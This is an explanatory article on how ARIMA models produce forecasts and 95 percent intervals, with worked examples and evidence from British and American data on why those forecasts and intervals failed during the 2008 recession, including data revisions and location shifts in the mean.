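# Why ARIMA forecasts and their 95 percent intervals fail in recessions

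## How an ARIMA model produces a forecast and a 95 percent interval

An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model forecasts a series of numbers from the series' past values. Economists use these models to forecast variables such as output, employment and prices, and they usually put a 95 percent interval around each forecast, a range that should contain the outcome 95 percent of the time. In recessions, output tends to come in below the forecast for several quarters in a row, and sometimes far below the bottom of the interval. Economists disagree about why. Most of their explanations concern different steps in calculating the forecast and the interval, so this section explains those steps first.

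### Origins, horizons and recessions

A time series is a set of measurements in order of time, such as a country's quarterly real gross domestic product (GDP, its total output adjusted for inflation). *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the forecast origin as the last known data point. The horizon is the number of periods from the origin to the date being forecast. A strictly univariate model uses only past values of the one series. A univariate model of GDP therefore reflects house prices, interest rates and news about banks only to the extent that they have already affected GDP.

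A model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) warns against confusing in-sample residuals with forecast errors. Residuals are the differences between the fitted model and the data used to fit it. They make the model look more accurate than it is at forecasting, because the statistician chose its parameters using the whole sample, including later values. Out-of-sample errors come from data not used in the fitting, and Chatfield reports that their variance is typically larger, sometimes much larger.

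The usual authority on American recessions is the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee of economists dates the peaks and troughs of economic activity. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The popular rule of two consecutive quarters of falling GDP is only a rough guide, because the 2001 recession did not have two such quarters in a row. The committee looks at monthly income, employment, spending, sales and industrial production, and waits until it has no doubt before it announces a date. It dated one recession from a peak in December 2007 to a trough in June 2009, but it announced the peak only on December 1, 2008, so a forecaster working in the summer of 2008 had no official word that a recession was under way.

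### The parts of the model

An autoregression (the AR in the name) predicts each value from the values just before it. With a single earlier value it is an AR(1):

yₜ − μ = φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

Here yₜ is the value in period t and μ (mu) is the mean of the series. The coefficient φ (phi) is the share of last period's deviation from the mean that carries over into this period. The shock εₜ (epsilon) is the part of yₜ that the model could not predict one period earlier.

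In a hypothetical economy, GDP grows by 0.7 percent in an average quarter, φ is 0.3, and shocks have a standard deviation, σ (sigma), of 0.5 percentage points. If growth last quarter was 1.7 percent, one percentage point above the mean, the forecast for this quarter is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1, or 1.0 percent.

The moving average (MA) part lets the forecast depend directly on earlier shocks as well as earlier values. It suits cases such as a strike, where output lost in one quarter partly comes back in the next.

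The I in ARIMA stands for "integrated" and refers to differencing, which means replacing a series with its changes from one period to the next. AR and MA terms on their own need a stationary series. Hewamalage and colleagues define a strictly stationary series as one in which the joint probability distribution of any stretch stays the same when the stretch is shifted in time. GDP is not stationary, because it climbs over the decades and has no fixed level to return to, but its growth rate may be.

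Hewamalage and colleagues object to papers that present ARIMA as able to handle non-stationarity in general, because its only method for doing so is differencing. Differencing turns a steady upward trend into a constant average growth rate. If average growth drops permanently or the shocks become larger, the differenced series is still non-stationary, and the model has no other way to correct for it.

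An ARIMA(p, d, q) model has p autoregressive terms, d rounds of differencing and q moving average terms. Writing wₜ for the change yₜ − yₜ₋₁, an ARIMA(1,1,1) model is

wₜ = c + φwₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

where c is a constant and θ (theta) is the weight on last period's shock. Larger values of p and q add more lags of the same kind. The growth example is an AR(1) for growth and so, near enough, an ARIMA(1,1,0) for the logarithm of GDP.

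### Choosing, fitting and checking

The usual way to build a model from data goes back to the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. *Stochastic Model Building*, the second part of their time series textbook with Reinsel, describes a loop of identification, estimation and diagnostic checking.

Identification means choosing p, d and q. The survey *Forecasting* (Franses and Meeran, 2020) explains how forecasters do this in practice. To choose d, they run unit-root tests, which check whether the data are compatible with a series that needs differencing. These tests have little power, so they often fail to rule out differencing when it isn't needed. To choose p and q, forecasters look at how strongly the series correlates with its own earlier values, or use software to compare candidate models on an information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

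The analyst then estimates the parameters, usually by maximum likelihood, which selects the values that make the observed data most probable. Ordinary least squares is enough when the model has no moving average terms.

In the checking stage, the forecaster examines the residuals, which should look like noise. If they are still correlated, some predictable pattern remains and the forecaster starts the loop again. The whole loop uses only data the forecaster already has, so a model can pass every check and still be wrong about the next quarter.

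### Where the forecast goes

To make a forecast, the statistician writes the model's equation for a future date, fills in the values already observed and sets every future shock to zero. *Forecasting*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, explains that future shocks are independent of everything up to the forecast origin, so the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which is zero.

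For an AR(1), repeating this step gives the forecast at horizon h:

forecast = μ + φʰ(yₜ − μ)

Because φ lies between −1 and 1, its powers shrink toward zero and the forecast returns toward the mean. Cryer and Chan's textbook chapter *Forecasting* gives an example using colour measurements from an industrial process, with a mean of 74.3, a φ of 0.57 and a last observed value of 67. The forecasts are 70.1 one period ahead, 71.9 two ahead, 73.9 five ahead and 74.3 ten ahead. In a stationary series, the correlation between two values fades as the gap between them grows, and that correlation is the only reason to forecast anything other than the mean.

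In the growth example φ is smaller, so the forecasts return to the mean faster. Suppose GDP shrinks by 1 percent in one quarter, which is 1.7 points below the mean. The forecasts for the next four quarters are 0.19, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.69 percent. Right after a severe contraction, then, the model forecasts that growth will resume at once and be almost back to normal within three quarters. The forecasts would be the same if that quarter came in the middle of a long slump.

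The simplest differenced model for the level of a series is the random walk with drift, in which each value equals the previous value plus a constant (the drift) plus a shock. Its forecast is a straight line that starts from the last observation and rises each period by the drift, which is the average past change. A model of GDP with autoregressive growth produces nearly the same line, after a short bend at the start. A negative shock lowers the starting point of the line but not its eventual slope. In the example, a shock of −1 percent lowers the forecast level of GDP by about 1.4 percent in the long run, which is 1/(1 − 0.3), and the forecast then climbs at 0.7 percent a quarter as before. The formula includes neither a rebound to the old path nor a self-reinforcing decline.

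### From shocks to an interval

The forecast error consists of the shocks that the forecaster set to zero. For an AR(1), substituting the equation into itself h times gives

error at horizon h = εₜ₊ₕ + φεₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + φʰ⁻¹εₜ₊₁

The latest shock enters the forecast error in full. The shock one period earlier has partly faded and enters with weight φ, the shock two periods earlier enters with weight φ², and so on back to the first shock after the forecast origin.

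Cryer and Chan show that the forecast errors of every ARIMA model have this form, with general weights in place of the powers of φ. Statisticians call them psi weights. The weight ψⱼ is the effect of a shock on the series j periods after it arrives, and ψ₀ is always 1. Since the shocks are independent and all have variance σ², their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

variance of the error at horizon h = σ²(1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψₕ₋₁²)

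The standard deviation of the forecast error is the square root of its variance. The error is a weighted sum of future shocks, so if the shocks follow a normal distribution, the error does too. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95 percent of the time, so the 95 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast error.

The psi weights determine how the interval widens. In a stationary model they decay towards zero and the width levels off. In the lecture slides *Prediction Limits*, Hitchcock computes intervals for the colour series of 60.4 to 79.9 one period ahead, 60.7 to 83.2 two ahead and 62.4 to 86.2 ten ahead, by which point the interval has practically stopped growing. In a differenced model the weights do not decay to zero, because a shock to growth permanently changes the level, so the interval widens without limit.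 For a random walk every weight is 1 and the forecast error variance h periods ahead is hσ².

### The growth example in full

If growth at the forecast origin is exactly average, 0.7 percent, the forecast for every later quarter is also 0.7 percent. The one-quarter-ahead error has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval is 0.7 ± 0.98, or about −0.3 to 1.7 percent. The interval for growth in any single quarter after that is barely wider.

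Most people care more about how far output moves over a year, which is roughly the sum of growth in four quarters, since compounding hardly matters at these sizes. A shock in the first quarter changes growth in that quarter and, by smaller and smaller amounts, in the next three, so its weight in the yearly total is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 = 1.417. Shocks in the second, third and fourth quarters have weights of 1.39, 1.3 and 1. These are the psi weights of the ARIMA(1,1,0) model for the level, which Cryer and Chan give as (1 − φʲ⁺¹)/(1 − φ).

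| Quarters ahead | Weight added | Forecast of total growth (%) | Standard deviation | 95 percent interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.3 to 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.82 | −0.2 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.0 to 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.417 | 2.8 | 1.29 | 0.3 to 5.3 |

The squared weights sum to 6.63. Multiplying by σ², which is 0.25, gives a variance of 1.66 and a standard deviation of about 1.29. Without the carry-over from quarter to quarter, the standard deviation would be exactly 1, so a φ of 0.3 increases it by nearly 30 percent.

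The four-quarter interval lies entirely above zero, so any fall in output over the year is outside it. Under the model, the probability of such a fall is about 1.5 percent. A fall of 4 percent is 6.8 points below the forecast, or 5.3 standard deviations, and under a normal distribution the probability of an outcome that low is roughly one in 15 million. When an economy does shrink by 4 percent in a year, it is far more plausible that something in the model was wrong than that such a rare event occurred by chance.

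### What the 95 percent depends on

The coverage of an interval is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. A 95 percent interval actually has 95 percent coverage only if all of the following conditions hold.

- The model has the right form. Chatfield describes a series for which a stationary AR(2) and a differenced ARIMA(1,1,0) both fitted plausibly. The differenced model gave much wider intervals, and these turned out to be the more realistic ones after a large and perhaps unforeseeable rise near the end of the data.
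- The forecaster knows the parameters exactly. In their own chapter called *Forecasting*, Box, Jenkins and Reinsel proceed as if this were so, on the ground that estimation errors do little harm unless the data are few. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (1999), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, point out that the standard interval just puts estimates where the true values belong and adds nothing for the uncertainty in them. That uncertainty can be large. The colour series has 35 observations, and the standard error of its φ of 0.57 is 0.14.
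- The mean and the dynamics stay constant, both in the sample and after the origin. If average growth falls, the forecasts go on returning to the old average.
- The typical size of the shocks, σ, stays constant too. An estimate of σ from calm years gives an interval fit for calm years.
- The shocks are independent draws from a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare.

The second and third conditions are harder to separate than the list suggests. Smith and Jarvis (2015), in *Prediction Intervals with ARIMA Processes*, consider a series that has stayed within a narrow range throughout its recorded history. Standard fitting may produce a model that returns quickly to the middle of that range, but the same data could almost as plausibly have come from a process drifting slowly towards a value well outside it. When the history is short and varies little, an apparent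 change in the mean may therefore be partly due to a poor estimate of the mean in the first place.

Chatfield still recommends the formula for its simplicity, although he finds that its intervals are too narrow on average even in ordinary times. He wants forecasters to tell their readers that the formula assumes "the future is like the past with all the dangers this entails". He thinks no method of computing forecasts or intervals is likely to succeed when the underlying structure changes suddenly.

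### Fixed and moving origins

Forecasters can test a model on a recession in two ways, which can give quite different impressions of how badly it did. With a fixed origin, the forecaster stops the data at one date, say the end of 2007, and forecasts every later quarter from there. With a moving origin (often called a "rolling" origin), the forecaster predicts one quarter ahead, adds the actual outcome to the data, and then predicts the next quarter.

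Suppose that GDP in the example shrinks by 1 percent in each of four quarters, starting from a quarter of average growth. From the fixed origin, the forecast is 0.7 and the error is −1.7 every quarter, which adds up to the 6.8-point miss above. From a moving origin, the first error is also −1.7. Under the updating rule Hitchcock gives, the next forecast is the old one plus the latest error multiplied by the relevant psi weight, or 0.7 + 0.3 × (−1.7) = 0.19. The forecast stays at 0.19 for the last two quarters because growth is −1 each time. Updating therefore reduces the error after the first quarter to −1.19, a 30 percent improvement. The interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.8 to 1.2, so all four outcomes still fall below it.

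When the origin moves, the forecaster can keep the original parameter estimates and only feed in new data, or can re-estimate the model at each step, using either the whole history or a window of recent years. Tashman (2000), a study of out-of-sample test design, recommends moving origins, re-estimation and more than one test period when there is only a single series. The result of a test from one fixed origin depends heavily on the date chosen, and in a recession, moving the origin by two quarters can change the conclusion.

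The design of the test also affects how strongly a run of misses counts against the model. If the model is right, its one-step errors are independent. Four negative errors in a row would then happen one time in 16, which is weak evidence against the model. Four outcomes in a row below the bottom of their one-step intervals should happen less than once in two million times, which is strong evidence against it. Errors in forecasts made from a single origin are not independent, because they share the early shocks. For the level of GDP in the example, the errors one and two quarters ahead have a correlation of about 0.8. One bad shock just after the origin can keep output below the forecast path for years, even if every later shock is zero and every assumption on the list is true.

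## What forecasts based on pre-2008 data got wrong

In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) tested univariate models on the 2008 recession in Britain. They fitted a range of models to UK real GDP from 1958Q1 to 2007Q4, then forecast each quarter from 2008Q1 to 2011Q2 one quarter ahead, moving the forecast origin forward each time. This gave 14 forecasts for most models.

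### British output

The main variable was annual growth, the change in GDP from the same quarter a year earlier. The basic model was an autoregression (AR), and a computer program chose which of the last eight quarters it used. The intercept-corrected version adds the model's latest forecast error to its next forecast. The random walk forecasts that annual growth will stay where it was last quarter. Castle and colleagues also tried a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several variables from one another's past values, in this case growth, inflation and the Bank of England's interest rate.

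They report the bias, which is the average of outcome minus forecast, and the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), which measures the typical size of a miss and gives large misses more weight. A negative bias means the forecasts were too high on average. All figures are in percentage points.

| Method | Annual growth, bias | Annual growth, RMSFE | Quarterly growth, bias | Quarterly growth, RMSFE |
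|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | −1.128 | 1.646 | −1.524 | 3.175 |
| AR, intercept-corrected | −0.103 | 0.980 | −0.662 | 2.195 |
| Random walk | −0.114 | 1.614 | −0.650 | 2.249 |
| VAR | −1.214 | 2.035 | −1.496 | 3.308 |
| VAR, differenced | −0.024 | 1.144 | −0.754 | 2.168 |

The quarterly figures seem to be at annual rates, which are about four times the growth in the quarter itself. Otherwise, a typical one-quarter miss of 3 points would be implausibly large, since British GDP fell by about 6 percent over the whole recession.

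The plain autoregression's forecasts of annual growth were more than a percentage point too high on average, even though the model received the latest GDP figure every quarter. This bias accounts for 47 percent of the model's mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors around their average. The random walk removed nearly all of the bias but was almost as inaccurate because its errors varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.61 points compared with 1.20 for the autoregression.

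The random walk's small bias is weak evidence of accuracy, because its forecasts were far too high as growth fell and too low as it recovered, and these errors mostly cancelled. Its error in any quarter is the change in annual growth since the previous quarter, so its errors over 14 quarters add up to the difference between annual growth in 2011Q2 and in 2007Q4, about −1.6 points, whatever happened in between. The errors of intercept correction cancel in the same way, since each is the change in the plain model's error. The better evidence for intercept correction is its RMSFE, which is 40 percent lower than the plain model's for annual growth and 31 percent lower for quarterly growth.

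Adding variables did not by itself improve the forecasts. The VAR did worse than the plain autoregression for annual growth. Only a differenced version of the VAR, which forecasts from recent changes and drops the old average, did well. Castle and colleagues also let their program add terms for outliers and shifts in the pre-2008 data. These terms reduced the autoregression's RMSFE to 1.382 for annual growth but raised it to 3.450 for quarterly growth.

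Economists call it forecast failure when a model forecasts significantly worse than its past record suggested it would. Castle and colleagues found forecast failure in the plain AR and VAR models but not in the corrected or differenced ones. Part of that difference arises because the corrected methods have larger error variances and therefore wider bands, so their forecast errors must be larger to count as failure.

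None of these forecasts could have been made in 2008, because Castle and colleagues used the same set of GDP figures, published in July 2011, for fitting, forecasting and scoring. They avoided combining successive releases because a change in statistical methods, such as the UK's adoption of annual chain-linking in 2003, can create jumps in the combined data that look like changes in the economy. As a result, their models used better figures for 2008 than any forecaster had at the time.

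### British unemployment

In a second exercise, Castle and colleagues forecast the UK unemployment rate and found no forecast failure. They fitted their models to annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast each year from 2009 to 2014 one year ahead. Most of these models are multivariate and combine unemployment with the gap between the real long-term interest rate and the growth rate of GDP, on the theory that unemployment rises when borrowing costs exceed growth.

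The univariate random walk had a bias of 0.078 points and an RMSFE of 0.995. The two-variable VAR had an RMSFE of 0.901, which intercept correction raised to 1.101. Because there was no lasting shift to correct, the correction mostly carried one year's noise into the next year's forecast.

British unemployment rose much less than the fall in output suggested it would. A 2 percent fall in GDP in the early 1990s had taken unemployment from 7 to 10 percent, while the 6 percent fall in 2008–09 took it from 5.5 to only 8 percent. A model fitted to 1990–2008 data that forecast unemployment from GDP growth therefore predicted a much larger rise than occurred. A version that included the interest rate did far better, because the Bank of England had cut rates almost to zero.

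There are only six forecasts, and they begin after the first year of the recession. The sample also goes back to 1865 and includes the mass unemployment between the world wars, so the rise in unemployment was probably less unusual relative to the models' data. In two other periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–49 and 1975–80, the simple and corrected methods beat the standard models. Similarly, *4Cast Lab* (2026) reports that linear models chosen on US unemployment data up to early 2010 did 9 to 35 percent worse than a random walk over the following 15 years, which include the jump from 4.4 to 14.8 percent in April 2020.

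### An ARIMA forecast of American output

The British exercise reports average errors but not how often GDP fell outside an interval. *Comprehensive Time-Series Regression Models Using Gretl* (Shi, 2014) gives a full ARIMA forecast of US real GDP with its 95 percent intervals. Shi fitted an ARIMA(1,1,0) to quarterly data from 1980Q1 to 2006Q1, in billions of 2005 dollars. The estimated average increase is $67 billion a quarter, the autoregressive coefficient φ is 0.33, and the shocks have a standard deviation of $55 billion. Shi forecast the next 28 quarters, through 2013Q1, all from 2006Q1.

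All 28 forecasts were too high. GDP was inside the interval for the first ten quarters and below it for the other 18, starting in 2008Q4. Shi calls the forecasts fairly accurate, which is hard to reconcile with intervals that contained only 36 percent of the outcomes. The 18 misses are not independent evidence, however, because all the forecasts were made from the same starting quarter.

The model predicted growth after the recession roughly correctly but missed a lasting fall in the level of GDP. From 2009Q2 to 2013Q1, GDP rose by an average of 70 billion a quarter, close to the model's 67 billion, but it started 1,112 billion below the forecast and was still 1,068 billion below at the end. GDP came closer to the bottom of the 95 percent interval largely because the interval kept widening.

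Starting the forecast in early 2006 makes the test easier for the model to pass, because the interval had two years to widen by 2008. Shi did not publish a forecast from just before the recession, but the coefficients and data are enough to calculate one. The table compares Shi's forecast with one from the same equation with 2007Q4 as the origin, and with one-quarter-ahead forecasts from a moving origin. All of them use Shi's coefficients.

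| Quarter | Actual GDP | Forecast from 2006Q1 (95% interval) | Forecast from 2007Q4 (95% interval) | One quarter ahead (interval ±108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008Q1 | 13,267 | 13,478 (13,050–13,906) | 13,389 (13,282–13,497) | 13,389 |
| 2008Q2 | 13,311 | 13,545 (13,088–14,002) | 13,455 (13,276–13,634) | 13,292 |
| 2008Q3 | 13,187 | 13,612 (13,128–14,096) | 13,522 (13,285–13,758) | 13,370 |
| 2008Q4 | 12,884 | 13,679 (13,169–14,189) | 13,589 (13,304–13,873) | 13,191 |
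| 2009Q1 | 12,711 | 13,746 (13,212–14,281) | 13,656 (13,330–13,982) | 12,829 |
| 2009Q2 | 12,701 | 13,813 (13,255–14,371) | 13,723 (13,359–14,086) | 12,699 |

The forecast made from 2007Q4 was for GDP to grow 3 percent by 2009Q2. GDP instead fell 4.7 percent, ending 5.5 standard deviations below the forecast, and it was below the 95 percent interval in five of the six quarters. The one-quarter-ahead forecasts were better, but GDP was still below their intervals in four of the six quarters. The largest miss was in 2008Q4, when GDP was 308 billion, or 5.6 standard deviations, below the forecast. By 2009Q2 the one-quarter-ahead forecast was almost exactly right.

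These misses look more extreme because Shi modelled GDP in dollars. A shock of $55 billion therefore counted as typical both in 1980, when it was 0.9 percent of GDP, and in 2008, when it was 0.4 percent. As a share of GDP, Shi's residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percent over the whole sample, so a model in logarithms would have had intervals around 70 percent wider in 2008. By a rough calculation, only 2008Q3 and 2008Q4 would then have fallen below the one-quarter-ahead interval. In forecasts made from 2007Q4, GDP would still have been more than three standard deviations below the forecast from 2008Q4 onwards. Shi's model missed by 2.3 percent of GDP in 2008Q4, which was less than its largest miss in the fitting period, 2.9 percent in 1980Q2, nearly thirty years earlier.

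The model passed Shi's tests of the residuals for normality, leftover correlation and changing volatility only because Shi used a 2 percent significance level. At the more usual 5 percent level, it would have failed all three. An ARIMA(1,1,1) scored better on an information criterion and had wider intervals, but its forecasts were slightly worse (a root mean squared forecast error of 907 billion against 855 billion), and GDP fell below its intervals in the same 18 quarters as with the first model.

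### Forecasters with more information

Unlike the ARIMA forecasts above, the forecasts below draw on more than one data series. Most are judgmental, meaning that economists study many series and models and then settle on a number. Two come from formal models that use several labour-market series. Professional forecasters could also see falling house prices and failing banks, which a univariate model of GDP does not include.

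In October 2007, research staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast growth of 2.6 percent for 2008, according to Potter's *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (2011). Based on forecasters' errors from 1986 to 2006, most of them made during the calm Great Moderation, growth should have been within 1.3 points of the forecast 70 percent of the time. The estimate available in 2011 was −3.3 percent, 5.9 points below the forecast. The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 had a 70 percent band of plus or minus 0.7 points, but it missed by 4.4 points, or more than 6 million people. Potter notes that the unemployment error would be six standard deviations under a normal distribution, and adds that the normal assumption is wrong.

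Shi's equation does about as badly. From 2007Q4 it forecasts growth of 2.0 percent over 2008. Actual growth in Shi's data is also −3.3 percent, so the forecast is 5.3 points too high. The equation has the advantage of using revised data and two more quarters of it than the New York staff had. A version in logarithms would have forecast close to 3 percent. Just before the recession, the staff's wider information therefore did not give them a noticeably better forecast of output.

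The staff published probabilities as well as single numbers, and these leaned towards bad outcomes throughout. Even so, they did not put the probability of a recession as deep as the actual one above 15 percent until November 2008. Potter considers complacency after years of stability the biggest failure, but also blames a misreading of the housing boom, too little study of new kinds of mortgage finance, and too little weight on how financial trouble and a weak economy reinforce each other.

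*Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession* (Stekler and Talwar, 2011) examines the *Wall Street Journal*'s monthly survey of 50 to 60 business economists. In November 2007, they predicted on average that growth would pick up during 2008 and reach an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the last quarter. By March 2008, they put the chance of a recession within a year at 64.5 percent, yet their average growth forecast was still positive for every quarter of 2008. In September, they still expected growth of 0.6 percent in the fourth quarter.

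After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the economists lowered their forecast for fourth-quarter growth to −1.2 percent in October, −3.0 in November and −4.3 in December. The official figure 90 days after the end of the quarter was −6.3 percent. The economists were still too optimistic, but outside information clearly helped them move in the right direction within weeks. Shi's equation, given GDP up to 2008Q3, forecasts fourth-quarter growth of about 0.1 percent at an annual rate, and it cannot change that forecast until the next GDP figure arrives. After the recession ended, the economists forecast too little growth for the second half of 2009.

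The Federal Reserve Board's staff, who forecast for the committee that sets interest rates, were also late to forecast the downturn. *Forecasts of Economic Activity in the Great Recession* (Sahm, 2015) reports that in June 2008 they expected GDP to grow by 1 percent in 2008 and 2.5 percent in 2009. In December 2008, they put growth for 2008 at −0.5 percent.

In the Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting Unemployment in Real Time during the Great Recession*, Tasci and Treanor (2015) compared unemployment forecasts from the Federal Reserve Board staff, a survey of professional forecasters and two statistical models. Both models used the rates at which people find and lose jobs. One was a VAR that also used vacancies and new claims for unemployment benefit, and the other produced forecasts that returned towards a long-run trend. In 2007Q3, when unemployment was about 4.7 percent, all four sets of forecasts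 missed the coming rise. None of the forecasts made in 2008Q3, well into the recession, went above 6 percent, but unemployment reached nearly 10 percent at the end of 2009.

After the recession ended, the survey forecasts were close to the actual unemployment rate, while those from the Board staff and the trend-based model were still too low. The VAR forecast was now too high, with unemployment passing 13 percent by mid-2011. The model did not revert strongly to a long-run level, so it extrapolated the recent rise.

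US unemployment rose more than past recessions would have suggested for the fall in GDP, and Tasci and Treanor give this as one reason for the forecast misses. In Britain, unemployment rose less than the fall in GDP would have suggested. A forecaster who predicted unemployment from GDP would therefore have been too optimistic in the US and too pessimistic in Britain. Adding a second variable to a forecast is useful only while its relationship with the first one holds.

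### How data revisions affect the comparison

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP soon after a quarter ends and revise it for years. Stekler and Talwar compare US growth as published 90 days after each quarter with the figures available in 2011, all in percent at annual rates.

| Quarter | Published after 90 days | As known in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007Q4 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 2008Q1 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
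| 2008Q2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 2008Q3 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| 2008Q4 | −6.3 | −6.8 |
| 2009Q1 | −5.5 | −4.9 |

In the summer of 2008, forecasters saw an economy that was growing slowly. The official measure of growth over the previous year did not turn negative until the figures for 2008Q4 came out, and the Cleveland Fed economists report that it then showed a fall of only 0.2 percent. The published fall over 2008 was revised to 2 percent by late 2009, 3.3 percent in 2011, and about 2.75 percent by 2015. The New York staff had forecast growth of 2.6 percent, which missed the first published figure by 2.8 points. That error is less than half the one Potter reports, but more than twice the 1.3 points that the staff's 70 percent band allowed.

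Potter made the same point in reply to readers' comments, and suggested judging forecasts of the real economy by unemployment, which the government hardly revises. Revisions therefore hardly change the 4.4-point error on that measure. The Cleveland Fed economists likewise think that poor GDP data contributed to the early misses in unemployment but cannot be the main reason for those of late 2009, when the first GDP figures were close to the revised ones. Sahm adds that the Board staff partly allowed for the bad data. In December 2008 they took the sharp rise in unemployment as a sign that the economy was weaker than the spending figures showed, and their forecasts of how far output would be below its potential in 2009 and 2010 were close to later estimates.

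Employment figures are less reliable than the unemployment rate. The web page *Monthly Nonfarm Payroll Employment Forecasts* lists one-month-ahead forecasts of the number of US jobs from April 2009 to May 2010, with successive official figures for each month. For November 2009, the forecast was a loss of 131,000 jobs. The first official figure was a loss of 11,000, but the figure published two months later was a gain of 64,000, which increased the measured error from 120,000 to 195,000.

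More accurate data at the forecast origin would have reduced an ARIMA model's error for 2008Q3, but most of the error would have remained. Growth in 2008Q2 was estimated at an annual rate of 2.8 percent after 90 days and later revised to 0.6 percent, a difference of about 0.55 points in quarterly growth. A model with a φ of 0.33 carries a third of that difference into the next quarter, so the early figure would have raised its forecast for 2008Q3 by about 0.2 points. Even with revised data, Shi's equation overestimated GDP in that quarter by 1.4 percent.

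Intercept correction is more exposed to errors in the latest figure. A random walk for growth carries the whole error into the forecast, while an intercept-corrected AR(1) carries 1 + φ times the error, because the figure enters the forecast with weight φ and the correction with weight 1. That is a third more than the random walk when φ is 0.33, and about three-quarters more at the 0.77 that Castle and colleagues estimate for British annual growth. The good British results for intercept correction all use 2011 data, so they are probably better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time. Castle and colleagues accept that measurement error might limit these methods in practice. Early figures can also overstate a fall. The recession of 1973–75 first appeared as a 7.5 percent fall in US GDP and now appears as 3.1 percent, so a method that reacted fully to the early figures would have overreacted.

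### Judging forecasts by their worst quarters

Researchers who test forecasts on the 2008 recession choose the period because they know what happened in it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) examines the risk of choosing a test period this way, using one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US growth from 1985 to 2011. Each forecast used only the data available at the time and was compared with the second published estimate of growth. One model was an AR(2) with constant parameters, and the other let the coefficients and the typical size of the shocks drift over time.

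Over the whole period, the more flexible model had an average score of 0.292, against 0.330 for the constant model, on a measure of the entire forecast distribution where lower is better. When the comparison included only quarters with growth below 0.1 percent, about a tenth of the total, the constant model scored slightly better, at 0.654 against 0.659, and it was well ahead on another common measure. In a simulation, even a badly biased forecast that always predicted extreme values beat the best possible forecast when the comparison covered only extreme outcomes.

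Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, tested several models and judgmental forecasts of US growth on real-time data and found that accuracy differed greatly between phases of the business cycle. A ranking based on 2008–09 alone will therefore favour methods whose forecasts fall sharply after bad news or are low regardless. The 14 British quarters include two years of recovery, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. In the unemployment exercise, where there was no shift, intercept correction made the forecasts worse.

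## The view that the mean of the series shifted

In the British test, the plain autoregression forecast annual growth more than a percentage point too high on average, even though it received every new GDP figure. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, attribute such errors to a location shift, a change in the average to which a series returns. A model fitted before the shift keeps forecasting a return to the old average, so its errors tend to have the same sign until someone changes the model.

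Clements and Hendry want to explain forecast failure, in which a model's errors suddenly become much larger than its past errors. They distinguish this from poor forecasts in general. Forecasts of a volatile series are poor every year, but the usual interval is wide enough to allow for that.

### Two theories of forecasting

According to Castle and colleagues, the traditional theory of economic forecasting assumes that the model represents the economy well and that the structure of the economy hardly changes over the forecast period. If both assumptions hold, the forecaster need only fit the best model to the best data. The forecast errors will then be about as large as the residuals, and forecast failure should almost never happen.

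Clements and Hendry assume instead that every model is wrong in ways the forecaster does not know, and that economies evolve and sometimes shift abruptly. Many textbook results then no longer follow. The model that fits the past best may not forecast best, and intervals need not widen at longer horizons. In *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2008), the text of a 1993 lecture, Hendry adds that a variable with no causal role can forecast better than a true cause.

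Although these assumptions are loose, Clements and Hendry get definite predictions from them by listing the possible sources of forecast error and working out which ones average to zero.

### Seven sources of error

*Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) divides forecast errors into seven sources. The table gives an example of each for the hypothetical economy used earlier, in which growth averages 0.7 percent a quarter, φ is 0.3 and shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

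| Source of error | Example | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean changes after the forecast origin | Average growth falls from 0.7 to −1.0 percent | Not zero |
| Dynamics change after the forecast origin | φ rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the mean stays at 0.7 | Zero if the mean stays the same |
| Fitted model has the wrong mean or trend | The forecaster overlooked an old shift in the sample | Not zero |
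| Fitted model has the wrong dynamics | The model has one lag and the economy has two | Usually zero |
| Data at the forecast origin are wrong | The first estimate of last quarter's growth is too high | Can differ from zero |
| Parameters are estimates | The estimate of φ is 0.4 | Usually close to zero |
| New shocks arrive | A strike stops production | Zero |

When the average error is not zero, the forecasts are biased in the same direction every quarter, whereas errors that average zero only make them less precise.

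A change in φ does little harm to the forecasts if the mean stays the same. Suppose φ jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 while mean growth stays at 0.7. The old model's one-quarter-ahead forecast errors still average zero, and their standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.65, so the 95 percent interval covers about 87 percent of outcomes. In a simulation with two variables, Clements and Hendry changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 standard deviations of the shocks but kept the means fixed. The plot of the data looked almost the same as before, but it changed drastically when Clements and Hendry moved only the means, by three standard deviations.

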